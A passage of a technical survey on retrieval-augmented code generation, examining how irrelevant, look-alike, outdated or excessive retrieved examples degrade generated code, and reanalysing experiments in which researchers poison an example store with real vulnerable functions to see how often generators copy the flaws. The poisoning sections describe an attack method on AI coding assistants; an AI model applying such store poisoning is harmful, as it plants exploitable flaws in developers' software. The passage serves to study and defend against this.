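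The argument for retrieving documentation on interfaces that changed after a model's training ended is also by analogy. Training covers a function released last month no better than one from an obscure library, so its documentation should help for the same reason. But when an interface has changed, the model may use the old version from its training data instead of the new one, and a benchmark of rare functions cannot detect this.

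Retrieved examples add little when a strong model does ordinary programming with well-known libraries, and they can make its code worse. Seddik and colleagues recommend switching retrieval off when the retrieved code seems unlikely to fit the request, but their experiments tested choosing among finished solutions rather than switching retrieval off.

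## Experiments with irrelevant and outdated entries

An example store can make generated code worse even when all its contributors were honest and careful. Researchers have studied four causes: retrieved entries that are unrelated to the request, entries that resemble it but solve a different problem, entries that describe an old version of the code, and too many entries. Most of the models in these experiments are small or a few years old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current tools, and the differences between conditions are more useful.

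### Unrelated entries

A retriever with k = 5 returns five entries even if the store contains nothing useful, unless the operator also sets a minimum score. For a request to fetch a customer by name, one of the five might be this:

```python
# Retrieved entry: shrink an image to half its size
def shrink(image):
    return image.resize((image.width // 2, image.height // 2))
```

A programmer would skip it. Early experiments suggested that models were much worse at skipping things. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, put worked examples in the prompt of Llama-2-7B, a small open model, after corrupting some of the answers in the store. Two of their six tasks involve code. In GeoQuery the model turns a question about geography into a formal query, and in NL2Bash it turns an English description into a shell command. Some corrupted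 answers came from an entirely different task, and others were plausible but wrong answers written by GPT-4. These are the scores when the retriever chose the examples closest to the request:

| Corrupted answers in the store | GeoQuery, unrelated | GeoQuery, plausible | NL2Bash, unrelated | NL2Bash, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 44.2 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| 20% | 27.3 | 41.3 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
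| 40% | 17.5 | 38.5 | 20.0 | 30.2 |
| 60% | 10.0 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 27.5 |

Plausible wrong answers did far less damage than unrelated ones, perhaps because they still show the kind of output the task requires. Retrieving the closest examples also stopped helping. When 60% of the answers were unrelated, the model scored 10.0 on GeoQuery with the closest examples and 14.1 with randomly chosen ones.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because Llama-2 is long obsolete and retrievers don't normally find anything as strange as a geography question paired with the output of another task. The image function above, by contrast, matches its description.

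An off-topic example can even help. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When More Retrieval Hurts*, had models write code reviews, the short comments in which one programmer criticises another's change. They scored the reviews with BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, on one dataset covering nine programming languages and another covering only Java. Without an example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.84 on the first dataset and 5.12 on the second. With the best-matching old review in the prompt, it scored 12.32 and 12.96. A review picked at random raised the scores to 11.29 and 10.88, which is 84% and 73% of the gain from the best match.

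Most of the gain therefore came from showing the model what a review looks like. Without an example, it tended to explain the code instead of criticising it. If an experiment compares retrieval only with a prompt without examples, this effect will look like a benefit of the retriever. Few of the experiments on code include a random entry as a control.

### Similar code that solves another problem

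An entry that closely resembles the request is harder to ignore. Suppose the store has no function for fetching customers by name, so the retriever returns the one for orders:

```python
# Retrieved entry: fetch an order by its number
def get_order(db, number):
    return db.find_one("orders", id=number)

# Generated code that follows it too closely
def get_customer(db, name):
    return db.find_one("customers", id=name)   # should be name=name
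```

The generated function looks tidy and searches the wrong column.

*What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared similar code with two other kinds of material from the same project. The similar code consisted of the five snippets with the closest embeddings. The *context* was everything above the missing function in its file. The *API information* was the project's own functions that the correct solution calls. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that a piece of software offers to other code.)

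They tested every combination on CoderEval and RepoExec, two benchmarks in which a model writes a whole function for a real Python project and unit tests check it. The pass@1 percentages were:

| In the prompt with the request | GPT-4o mini, CoderEval | GPT-4o mini, RepoExec | Gemini 1.5 Flash, CoderEval | Gemini 1.5 Flash, RepoExec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3 | 16.6 | 17.4 | 16.9 |
| Similar code | 20.0 | 16.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
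| API information | 25.7 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 26.2 |
| Context | 30.4 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 31.0 |
| Similar code and API information | 22.2 | 25.4 | 19.1 | 27.3 |
| Context and similar code | 14.4 | 22.5 | 13.9 | 24.2 |
| Context and API information | 36.5 | 37.8 | 25.2 | 38.6 |
| All three | 19.6 | 29.9 | 22.2 | 32.7 |

Similar code on its own made little difference in three of the four columns. Adding it to prompts that already included the context lowered every score by 6 to 16 points. On CoderEval, GPT-4o mini did worse with the file and five similar snippets than with the request alone.

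In Gu and colleagues' experiments, adding similar code to the best combination lowered GPT-4o mini's score on CoderEval from 36.5% to 19.6%, a loss of 17 points, or nearly half of the tasks it had been solving. Their summary of the loss as "up to 15%" is therefore too low.

The search for similar code was allowed to use the correct solution, which no real system has, so poor searching doesn't explain this result. Gu and colleagues suggest instead that a project seldom contains a second function that does the same job. If a model only has to finish a line, a similar line elsewhere in the project is quite likely to be right, but if it has to write a whole function, the most similar code is usually a complete function that does a different job, and the model tends to imitate it. API information carries less of this risk, because knowing that `find_one` exists and which arguments it takes is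 useful whichever table the new function has to search.

Length may also play a part. Models solved some tasks with API information alone but failed them once the context was added, and the prompts for those tasks were much longer than for tasks solved both ways. Adding five snippets also lengthens a prompt. The study had no condition with an equal amount of neutral text, so its results don't show how much of the loss comes from misleading code and how much from added length.

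The gain from API information is an upper limit, because a list of the functions in the correct solution strongly hints at how that solution works. Gu and colleagues built AllianceCoder to see what a real system could achieve. It prompts the model to break the request into steps and describe the functions each step might need, then searches written descriptions of the project's functions for matches. GPT-4o mini scored 36.5% on CoderEval with AllianceCoder, the same as with the list from the correct solution, and 34.9% on RepoExec, three points lower than with that list.

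Oddly, it did this while finding fewer than half of the functions that the solutions call, even counting those already visible in the file. Gu and colleagues conclude that a partial list is enough. They may be right, but an exact tie between a partial list and a complete one also suggests some luck, since the benchmark has only 230 tasks.

Part of the context's benefit also comes from API information. Excluding the tasks it could solve from the request alone, GPT-4o mini solved 8 of 17 CoderEval tasks (47%) when the file already contained every project function the solution needed, and 20% when the file contained none. On RepoExec the gap was much smaller (28% against 24%), so the rest of the file evidently helps too.

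### Stale entries

A stale entry, such as a function from an out-of-date index, was correct when somebody added it, but the code has changed since. Here is a real case from Click, a Python library for building command-line tools, with the type annotations removed:

```python
# Retrieved entry, from before the change
def _nullpager(stream, generator, color): ...

# The same function after the change
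def _nullpager(stream, color): ...

# A call that follows the retrieved entry
_nullpager(stream, generator, color)   # one argument too many
```

By any measure of relevance, the old version is an excellent match. It comes from the right project and has the right name.

Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an experiment from cases like this one in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*. They searched the recent history of five Python libraries (Click, Flask, HTTPX, Requests and Rich) for commits, or saved changes, that altered a function's arguments. They used the version just before each commit as the stale entry and the version just after it as the current one. They found 31 candidates and kept 17, after removing unsuitable ones and then two that one of the models had failed even with the current version. In 13 of the 17, the two versions differ by a single argument.

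The model had to complete a small wrapper that calls the function. The researchers told it to treat the retrieved code as evidence about the project and included no dates or version labels in the prompt. In a first run, the identifiers attached to the snippets revealed which were current and which were outdated, so the researchers replaced them with neutral ones and ran everything again. A program then checked whether the output called the function in the current way, the old way, or neither.

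| Retrieved code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: current call | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: old call | GPT-4.1 mini: current call | GPT-4.1 mini: old call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 17 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Old version | 0 | 15 | 1 | 13 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the prompt contained only the old version of a function, Qwen made the outdated call in 88% of cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 76%. Both models made the outdated call for twelve of the functions. Of the 28 outdated outputs, 22 omitted an argument that the function now requires, and five included one that no longer exists. In the remaining output, Qwen rebuilt the old function and used it.

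When the prompt contained both versions, the old calls dropped to 4 of 17 for Qwen and 5 of 17 for GPT-4.1 mini. The order of the versions did not affect these totals. Both models did better than random choice, but it is unclear how they told the versions apart, since the prompt did not indicate which was newer.

The table in Weng and colleagues' paper supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that stale code is "actively misleading rather than merely uninformative". Retrieving the old version led to about as few correct calls as no retrieval (none and one out of 17 for the two models, compared with one and one). The kind of failure did change, since the models called the old version only when it was retrieved, but that is close to inevitable. In the example printed in the paper, the function's name appears only in the retrieved code, so a model that never sees this code can hardly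 call any version of the function. The one function that both models got right without retrieval was `Session.get` from Requests, which they probably knew from training. A comparison in which the task names the function would be fairer.

The models never made an old call when given the current version. The researchers also argue that this shows the models aren't simply copying the snippets, but a model that copied every snippet would produce the same result, along with the outdated calls in the other condition.

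Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 66% to 97% for Qwen's rate and 53% to 90% for GPT-4.1 mini's. Restoring the two excluded functions lowers Qwen's rate to 15 of 19, or 79%, so excluding them didn't create the effect. Weng and colleagues describe the design as an upper bound because the prompt tells the model to rely on the retrieved code. In their earlier pilot tests, where the task named the intended library or version, strong models followed the task and treated conflicting snippets as advisory.

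These mistakes are also easy to catch. In Python, a call with the wrong number of arguments stops with an error the first time it runs, so a test or a coding agent that runs its own work should find it. An update that changes what a function does but doesn't change its arguments would be much harder to notice. The experiment excluded such updates, renamed or deleted functions, and entries more than one commit out of date.

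As remedies, Weng and colleagues suggest labelling each entry with its commit or the date of the index, discarding indexed entries when the project changes, and checking before generation that the current version is among the retrieved ones. They tested none of these. The mixed results make the last one look promising, since simply having the current version in the prompt prevented most of the outdated calls. A date alone won't settle every case, because a project that still uses an older release of a library needs the older example. (How often answers on public sites are out of date is a matter for the section on those sites.)

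### Too many entries

Raising *k* makes it more likely that the entry the model needs is in the prompt. It also brings in more entries that the model doesn't need:

```python
# Entry 1: all that the request calls for
def find_by_name(db, table, name): ...

# Entries 2 to 5: correct, up to date and in the way
def find_by_number(db, table, number): ...
def find_by_email(db, table, email): ...
def find_latest(db, table): ...
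def find_all(db, table): ...
```

Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *MRCoder*, measured the trade-off with two small open models on CoderEval and on 1,462 tasks from DevEval, a larger benchmark of the same type. They removed near-copies of the answer, then used BM25 to retrieve whole functions and classes from the project. The scores are again pass@1 percentages, and the second column shows roughly how much text the entries added to the prompt on CoderEval.

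| Entries | Tokens added | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CoderEval | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, CoderEval | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DevEval | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, DevEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 25.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 1,700 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 15.8 | 24.1 |
| 5 | 3,100 | 37.0 | 30.0 | 15.9 | 23.2 |
| 7 | 4,600 | 35.2 | 28.3 | 15.0 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 7,300 | 33.5 | 23.9 | 15.3 | 23.5 |

On CoderEval, both models improve and then get worse as entries are added. With ten entries, DeepSeek-Coder solves three fewer of the 230 tasks than it does without retrieval, a difference that could easily be chance. It also solves 17 fewer than it does with three entries, which is less likely to be chance. On DevEval, nearly all the gain comes with the first three entries, and the scores then barely move.

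Wang, Zhang and Liu chose this range of values because preliminary runs had shown a turning point in it, so the table illustrates the effect but does not show how general it is. The best number of entries was three, five or seven, depending on the model and benchmark, and a larger model that handles long prompts better might well do best with more. Anyone who runs such a system has to try several values of *k* to find the right one.

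Scores peaked with fewer examples in the code-review experiment. On the nine-language dataset, the BLEU score was 12.32 with one retrieved review, 11.76 with three and 10.81 with five. On the Java dataset, the scores were 12.96, 11.74 and 10.80. Five carefully retrieved reviews scored slightly lower than one chosen at random. Meng and colleagues suggest that each added review has its own concerns and style, and that the model mixes them up. That makes sense for reviews, where one example shows the format and the rest mostly add other people's complaints. The result is a weaker guide to code, where a function may need three others.

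Errors in the store make additional examples riskier still. Gao and colleagues found that with corrupted answers, eight examples generally gave lower scores than two, whereas with clean answers more examples had helped. Each extra example is another chance to include a wrong one. (More examples can also affect security, which the next section covers.)

### Deciding whether to retrieve

The simplest remedy is to skip retrieval when it won't help. Repoformer, a system from 2024, uses a small model trained to predict whether the generator needs retrieved code for a given task. If the prediction is no, the system doesn't search, which also saves time.

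Wang, Zhang and Liu included Repoformer in their comparison, and it did only moderately well. On CoderEval with up to five entries, Qwen scored 30.9% with Repoformer and 37.0% with retrieval always on. On DevEval, Qwen's scores with Repoformer were almost the same as without any retrieval. Repoformer did better than constant retrieval where retrieval had become harmful: with up to ten entries on CoderEval, DeepSeek-Coder scored 27.4% with Repoformer and 23.9% with retrieval always on. These figures may understate Repoformer's performance, because they come from the developers of a competing method and because the small model that decides whether to retrieve was trained before it was paired with these two generators.

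Even a better predictor would only decide whether to retrieve at all, so whenever the system did retrieve, the prompt would still include misleading entries along with the useful ones.

### Filtering entries by their measured effect

A finer approach judges each entry by what it does to the model's output. Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh (2026), in *Hierarchical Embedding Fusion for Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, calculate how much an entry changes the probability that a model gives to the correct code:

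$$\Delta(x,c) = \log p(y^* \mid x, c) - \log p(y^* \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the code written so far, *c* the retrieved entry, and *y*\* the correct continuation. A positive Δ means that the entry made the correct code more likely, and a negative Δ means that it made it less likely. The researchers convert Δ to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) and keep an entry if the result is at least 0.55. That means Δ ≥ ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20, so an entry has to raise the probability of the correct code by at least 22%.

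Sorokin and colleagues used the same measure to pick out the test cases in which every retrieved piece had a negative predicted effect. They scored the output with CodeBLEU, which compares the wording and structure of generated code with a reference answer, on a scale up to 100. On these cases, a small Qwen model scored 18.10 without retrieval and 14.40 with 4,000 tokens of retrieved code, a loss of about a fifth. A loss was to be expected, since the researchers selected the cases for being harmful. The result shows how large the harm is when everything retrieved is bad, but not how often that happens.

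The paper's own system compresses the retrieved code into a few dozen vectors and feeds those to the model in place of the text. It scored 16.70 on the harmful cases, better than pasting in the retrieved code but worse than using no retrieved code.

Filtering mattered most in preparing the training data. The model started with a CodeBLEU score of 23.32 on the validation set. Training with randomly chosen context raised the score only to 24.53, while training with filtered context raised it to 36.20.

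The formula needs the correct answer, which a deployed system doesn't have, so Sorokin and colleagues use it only on training data. A system called CodeFilter goes further and trains a model to predict an entry's effect, but the predictions can be wrong. The formula also uses the reference code as its standard, so if that code is outdated, the filter will favour entries that are outdated in the same way.

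The MRCoder system uses rough drafts in place of the missing answer. It divides the retrieved entries into groups of four, and a small model writes a draft from each group. The system keeps the entries that define or use functions called in the draft, plus the entry in each group that most resembles that group's draft. A larger model then writes the final code from the entries that remain. With ten retrieved entries on CoderEval, this raised DeepSeek-Coder's score from 23.9% to 36.5% and Qwen's from 33.5% to 38.7%, with about half as much retrieved text in the prompt.

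This is the largest improvement among the filters, though MRCoder isn't always the best. On DevEval with seven or ten entries, DeepSeek-Coder scored 27.6% with LongCodeZip, which keeps only the most informative lines of code, and 26.3% with MRCoder. A filter based on drafts also needs the drafts to be roughly right. If a draft calls a function in its old form, the old entry matches it as well as the current one does.

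Gao and colleagues proposed another filter that works without the answer. It uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. An example with a wrong answer tends to have higher perplexity than similar examples with correct ones, so the filter replaces it with one of those neighbours. When 60% of the answers were unrelated, the filter raised the GeoQuery score from 10.0 to 24.4 and the NL2Bash score from 10.0 to 23.5. With clean answers, it lowered scores by one or two points.

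The method assumes that most of the neighbours are right. On the question-answering and reading tasks, its benefit shrank from ten points to less than one when the share of unrelated answers rose from 60% to 90%. The method also seems poorly suited to stale code, because a model that saw the old form of a function thousands of times in training may well assign the new form a lower probability than the old one.

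### Training the generator on noisy context

Developers can train the generator to handle irrelevant code in the prompt instead of filtering it out. In *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models this way to complete the next line of a file. Their 32,000 training examples include code from a project's relevant files and code from other files that isn't needed to complete the line.

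For each example, the model writes six attempts. A scoring function compares each attempt with the real line, counting the characters that would have to change and the variable, function and class names the two share. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to label which parts of the context were useful, because attempts that rely on the wrong parts generally score lower.

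The researchers then tested the model on 2,139 Java tasks from another benchmark, CrossCodeEval, with five retrieved snippets in each prompt. The figures are the percentages of generated lines that exactly matched the real ones.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Snippets from BM25 | Snippets from an OpenAI embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Without further training | 10.33 | 15.71 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.87 | 20.35 |
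| The new training method | 15.33 | 26.79 |

With BM25, the training raised exact matches from 10.33% to 15.33%. With the better retriever, it raised them from 15.71% to 26.79%. Switching to the better retriever without training therefore improved the score about as much as training with BM25 did.

The training helped more with the better retriever, by 11 points compared with 5 for the worse one. If it had mainly taught the model to ignore bad snippets, it should have helped more with the worse retriever. The model therefore seems to have learned at least as much about using good snippets. Dai and colleagues read the results slightly differently, as a sign that the model learned to pick out relevant information from noisy context.

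There is more direct evidence that the training reduced harm. On 3,000 Java completions from RepoBench, another benchmark, the untrained Qwen model got 631 right from the current file alone, and adding code from other files turned 128 of those into mistakes. After training, the number was 58. (The totals imply that both counts start from the same 631 successes of the untrained model, so some of the change may come from general improvement at the task.)

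This kind of training requires access to the model's weights, so customers of most commercial models can't use it. Exact matching is also limited, like BLEU, because it scores code without running it. The distracting code in the training set was ordinary code from the same projects, so the model got no practice in recognising an old version of the right function.

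## Experiments that add real vulnerable code to the store

The entries in the previous section did harm by accident, but researchers have also deliberately added code with known security holes to an example store to measure how often the holes appear in the generated code. The added code comes from real projects, where somebody later found and fixed the flaw. Gadey and colleagues describe an experiment from February 2025 as the first direct investigation of this kind. People usually quote its 48% figure, but its tables support a smaller effect than that figure suggests.

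### Twelve thousand functions in two versions

The code came from *ReposVul*, a dataset that Wang, Wen and colleagues (2024) built from 6,134 published flaws in 1,491 open-source projects. For each flaw, they kept the affected functions as they were before and after the patch. Patches often include unrelated changes, so they used a language model and several static analysers (programs that search code for signs of known weaknesses) to classify each changed file as related or unrelated to the flaw, and kept the file only if the two results agreed. Three researchers then checked 50 cases per programming language by hand and found 80% to 90% of the labels correct. Some flaws also lie in how one function calls another, so neither function looks wrong by itself. Some of the functions labelled vulnerable therefore probably contain no flawed code for a model to copy.

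The February experiment used 12,053 of these functions. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group that reused the collection, lists 6,956 functions in C, 2,810 in Java, 1,777 in Python and 510 in C++. The fixed versions made up the clean store. The language model DeepSeek-V2.5 described what each function does, and these descriptions served as the requests, so the store held a fixed version of the code for every request. Two of the researchers checked 100 descriptions per language and found 86% accurate.

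In most runs, the generator received the request and one retrieved function. The generators, all from 2024 or earlier, were GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama-3-8B, CodeLlama-13B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B). The experiments compared two retrievers, BM25 and the embedding model JINA.

The experiments involve two hypothetical attackers. The first can predict the request and adds one to nine vulnerable functions that closely resemble it. The second knows only the store's contents and adds vulnerable functions that resemble the most typical entries.

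DeepSeek-V2.5 also served as the LLM judge. It first summarised each flaw from its patch, for example as a missing check that lets the code read past the end of a string. It then used these summaries to check each generated program for the flaw that the requested function once had and for the flaws of any vulnerable functions in the prompt. A program with only other flaws counted as safe.

### When the attacker foresees the request

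These are the vulnerability rates for 0, 1, 3 and 9 poisoned entries. The last row gives the share of retrieved entries that were poisoned.

| Generator | JINA, 0 | JINA, 1 | JINA, 3 | JINA, 9 | BM25, 0 | BM25, 1 | BM25, 3 | BM25, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
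| CodeLlama | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Poisoned share of retrieved entries | 0 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

With JINA, the first poisoned entry does most of the damage, and eight more add only three to six points.

A single poisoned example raised the share of CodeLlama's programs flagged as vulnerable from 0.29 with a clean store to 0.48, so it accounts for about 19 of every 48 flagged programs. For GPT-4o, it accounts for 16 of 42. The 0.48 is the headline result, usually quoted as a single poisoned example making 48% of the generated code vulnerable, but that figure includes the programs that would have been flagged anyway. Lin and colleagues use the quoted claim to introduce their own work.

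"Single" is also misleading, because every request had its own poisoned entry, chosen to match it, and the researchers measured the effect on that request alone. One entry (0.008% of the store) may make one function vulnerable, but an attacker needs another entry to target a second function.

The researchers also conclude that models specialised in code are more susceptible than general ones. Most of that difference is in the absolute rates rather than in the increase from poisoning. The first poisoned entry added 19 points for each of the two code models and 16 points for each of the general ones.

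### A better retriever finds more poison

The researchers measured how closely each output resembled the fixed function, using CrystalBLEU, a variant of BLEU designed for code. With JINA and a clean store, three of the generators scored 0.75 to 0.77 and Llama-3 scored 0.60. With BM25, the scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.24. JINA ranked the requested function first for 79% of requests, and the generator then mostly copied it. BM25 ranked it first for only 14%, presumably because a description in English shares few words with C code.

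Poisoning the store hardly changed these scores. CodeLlama's fell from 0.77 to 0.75, and GPT-4o's stayed at 0.75. The researchers take this as a sign that the generated code remains as useful, although they ran none of it. A simpler explanation is that the vulnerable function closest to a request is usually the requested function before it was fixed. The two versions may differ by only a line or two, so a copy of either resembles the reference about equally well. If the poison had usually been some other function, the scores should have dropped sharply, because poison replaced the right answer in 38% of prompts.

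The retrieval figures are also consistent with this. A retriever that cannot distinguish the two versions should pick the vulnerable one in about half of the cases where it would have found the right function. The expected shares are 40% for JINA and 7% for BM25, and the measured shares with one poisoned entry were 38% and 5%. So the tie between safe and unsafe code in the first section's toy example seems to occur with a modern embedding model and real patches too.

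A retriever that is good at finding the right function is therefore equally good at finding its vulnerable counterpart. Across the four generators, one poisoned entry raised the vulnerability rate by an average of 17.5 points with JINA and 5 points with BM25. This is a poor reason to prefer BM25, which was safer here because it mostly failed to retrieve relevant code. It would presumably retrieve poisoned entries too on stores where it works well, such as the files of a single project, where names recur.

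The design also differs from ordinary use, because developers rarely request a function whose corrected version is already in the store. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. If the store had no fixed version, the poisoned entry would reach the prompt more often, but the clean-store baseline would also change because the generator would have no patched answer to copy.

### When the attacker cannot foresee the request

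An attacker who knows only the store needs far more poisoned entries. The table gives the rates with JINA. Each percentage is the number of poisoned entries divided by the number of clean ones, so at 100% poisoned entries make up half of the combined store.

| Poison added | None | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| CodeLlama | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
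| Poisoned share of retrieved entries | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Adding 20%, or about 2,400 vulnerable functions, brings CodeLlama to 0.36. The attacker has to add more than 9,600 to get roughly the exposure that one foreseen entry gives.

The last row rises in nearly equal steps, so the attacker gained nothing by choosing typical entries. If vulnerable versions of popular functions were also retrieved for requests for similar functions, the first 20% would have reached far more than a fifth of the prompts that 100% reached. The experiment was unlikely to show such a gain because every function has exactly one request. In real use, thousands of developers ask for a database query and almost nobody asks for an obscure driver routine, so poisoning examples of common tasks could affect a larger share of prompts than this table shows.

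Attackers who rely on existing flaws also have to take whatever code there is. A path-traversal flaw from a function that unpacks archives may be little use against a request for a log-file download, as Gadey and colleagues point out. (Entries written to fit a particular request are the subject of the next section.)

### How often the generator follows a poisoned entry

The two-condition formula from the first section can separate retrieval from imitation. With JINA and one poisoned entry, CodeLlama's rate rose from 0.29 to 0.48 while the entry reached 38% of prompts. If *a* is the amount by which a poisoned entry in the prompt raises the chance of a flaw, then

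$$0.48 = 0.29 + 0.38\,a, \qquad a = \frac{0.48 - 0.29}{0.38} = 0.50$$

A vulnerable example in the prompt seems to change the generated code from safe to vulnerable in about half of all requests. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives a fraction of 0.42.

The formula can be checked against the experiment's breakdown by type of weakness, which covers only the requests for which a vulnerable entry reached the prompt. With five foreseen entries, CodeLlama's overall rate was 0.51 and the poisoned share was 41%, which gives *a* = 0.54 and a predicted rate of 0.83 among the affected requests. CodeLlama's actual rates on the 25 listed types average 0.59, much lower than predicted.

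The two figures agree only if those requests would have had a rate of about 0.05 with a clean store. A low rate is plausible, because JINA would otherwise have found the fixed function for most of them. But the judge wrongly flags a larger share of safe functions than that, so the true effect of following is probably below 0.50. It could be nearer 0.30, the difference between 0.59 and the ordinary baseline.

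The BM25 results point to the same problem more directly. With three poisoned entries, the vulnerability rates of Llama-3 and CodeLlama rose by 0.08, although only 6% of the retrieved entries were poisoned. Even if every poisoned entry retrieved had turned a safe program into a vulnerable one, the rate would have risen by only 0.06, so something else must have contributed to the increase.

Chance is unlikely to be the cause with so many requests, especially since every BM25 rate with poison is above its baseline. The generators ran at temperature 0, which makes their output nearly repeatable, so a prompt without poison should have produced much the same program as before. The judge's extra checks don't explain the excess either, because they apply only when the prompt contains a vulnerable entry. If JINA's results contain an excess like BM25's with one entry (three or four points, assuming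 that half of the poison is followed), CodeLlama's 0.50 falls to about 0.41.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Depending on the language, the judge was right in 72% to 84% of the cases that the researchers checked by hand. Mistakes of this kind do not simply cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that medical statisticians use for imperfect tests:

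$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

*p̂* is the share of programs that the judge flags as vulnerable, and *θ̂* is the estimated share that actually are. The *sensitivity* *q*₁, also called recall, is the share of vulnerable programs that the judge flags. The *specificity* *q*₀ is the share of safe programs that it does not flag.

The researchers ran the judge on the original functions in both versions. For C it flagged 72% of the vulnerable ones, and 86% of everything it flagged was vulnerable. Since each vulnerable function has one fixed partner, it must have flagged about 12% of the fixed ones (0.72 × 0.14 / 0.86), which makes the specificity 0.88. CodeLlama's two rates then become

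$$\frac{0.48 - 0.12}{0.60} = 0.60, \qquad \frac{0.29 - 0.12}{0.60} \approx 0.28$$

This judge's false alarms and misses cancel out at a rate of 0.30. The figure for the clean store is close to 0.30, so correcting for these errors barely changes it. The higher figure is an underestimate, because misses outnumber false alarms above 0.30.

This is an illustration rather than a better estimate. It applies error rates for C to a mixture of four languages, and error rates for code that people wrote to code from a model. The researchers also checked 95 of GPT-4o's C programs by hand, from runs with five poisoned entries. Those results imply a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of only about 0.73, which changes the picture considerably:

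| CodeLlama with JINA | Clean store | One poisoned entry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the judge counted | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Corrected with the original C functions | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Corrected with the hand-checked C programs | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

With a clean store, the estimated rate of vulnerable code is either more than a quarter or close to zero, depending on the correction. The low estimate could be right. JINA retrieved the fixed function for 79% of requests and BM25 for only 14%, yet the judge's vulnerability rates for the clean store average 0.25 with JINA and 0.26 with BM25. Either seeing the fixed function doesn't make the generated code more secure, or the judge wrongly flagged many of the programs in the clean runs.

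The poison's effect gets larger under both corrections. However, both assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in clean and poisoned runs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. In its comparison of two models on biology questions, using one shared correction gave a negative difference with high confidence, although the true difference was positive. The judge there was much worse than this one, but the concern still applies because this judge has more patterns to look for in poisoned runs, and so more chances to raise a false alarm. To explain the whole rise for CodeLlama, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to go from 12% in clean runs to about 39% in poisoned ones. An increase that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could easily account for part of the rise.

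### Number of examples, similarity, language and type of flaw

The researchers varied several other things. These comparisons are weaker, because the vulnerability rates they report for them come only from poisoned stores.

Retrieving three examples instead of one raised the average rate slightly. With five foreseen entries, it rose from 0.46 to 0.49 with JINA and from 0.33 to 0.34 with BM25. Llama-3 was the most sensitive, and its rate rose from 0.35 to 0.43 in one blind-poisoning condition. GPT-4o's rate fell by one or two points under blind poisoning, so the increase was less consistent than the researchers describe. A prompt with three examples may also contain more vulnerable ones, which gives the judge more patterns to check for. That alone could produce a rise of this size.

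The generated code was vulnerable more often when the retrieved example closely matched the request. With foreseen poison, the rate was 0.28 when similarity was below 20% and 0.53 when it was above 80%. The researchers suggest that generators copy a close match more faithfully. But close matches were also poisoned far more often (42% against 8%), and the poisoned share seems to explain most of the pattern. In three groups with a poisoned share of 27% to 29%, the rates were 0.42, 0.44 and 0.47, although similarity ranged from 60% to 100%. In three other groups, with a poisoned share of 14% or 15%, the rates were 0.32, 0.35 and 0.35.

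The researchers also report that C++ is the riskiest language and Java the most resistant, but it would be premature to rank languages by risk. C++ had the highest average rate in all four combinations of retriever and attacker, though with JINA and foreseen poison the languages were almost level, at 0.45 for C and Python, 0.46 for Java and 0.47 for C++. The later study by Lin and colleagues, which used different tasks and another way of detecting flaws, found nearly the reverse. With a clean store, 76% of its C++ programs were secure, the highest share of the four languages, compared with only 43% of its Java programs. Foreseen poison then reduced the secure share most for C++, by 14 points, compared with 5 for C.

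The rates differed more between types of weakness. Among requests that received a vulnerable example, the average rate with foreseen poison was 0.79 for cross-site request forgery (CWE-352), in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site. It was 0.62 for SQL injection, the flaw in the customer function, and 0.36 for unrestricted file uploads (CWE-434). Without the rates for a clean store, nobody can tell how much of this is due to the examples. The rate for request forgery was almost the same under blind poisoning, at 0.78. Protection against request forgery is also often outside the function that handles the request, so a judge that sees only that function may call it vulnerable when the finished application would be safe.

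### Do the results hold up?

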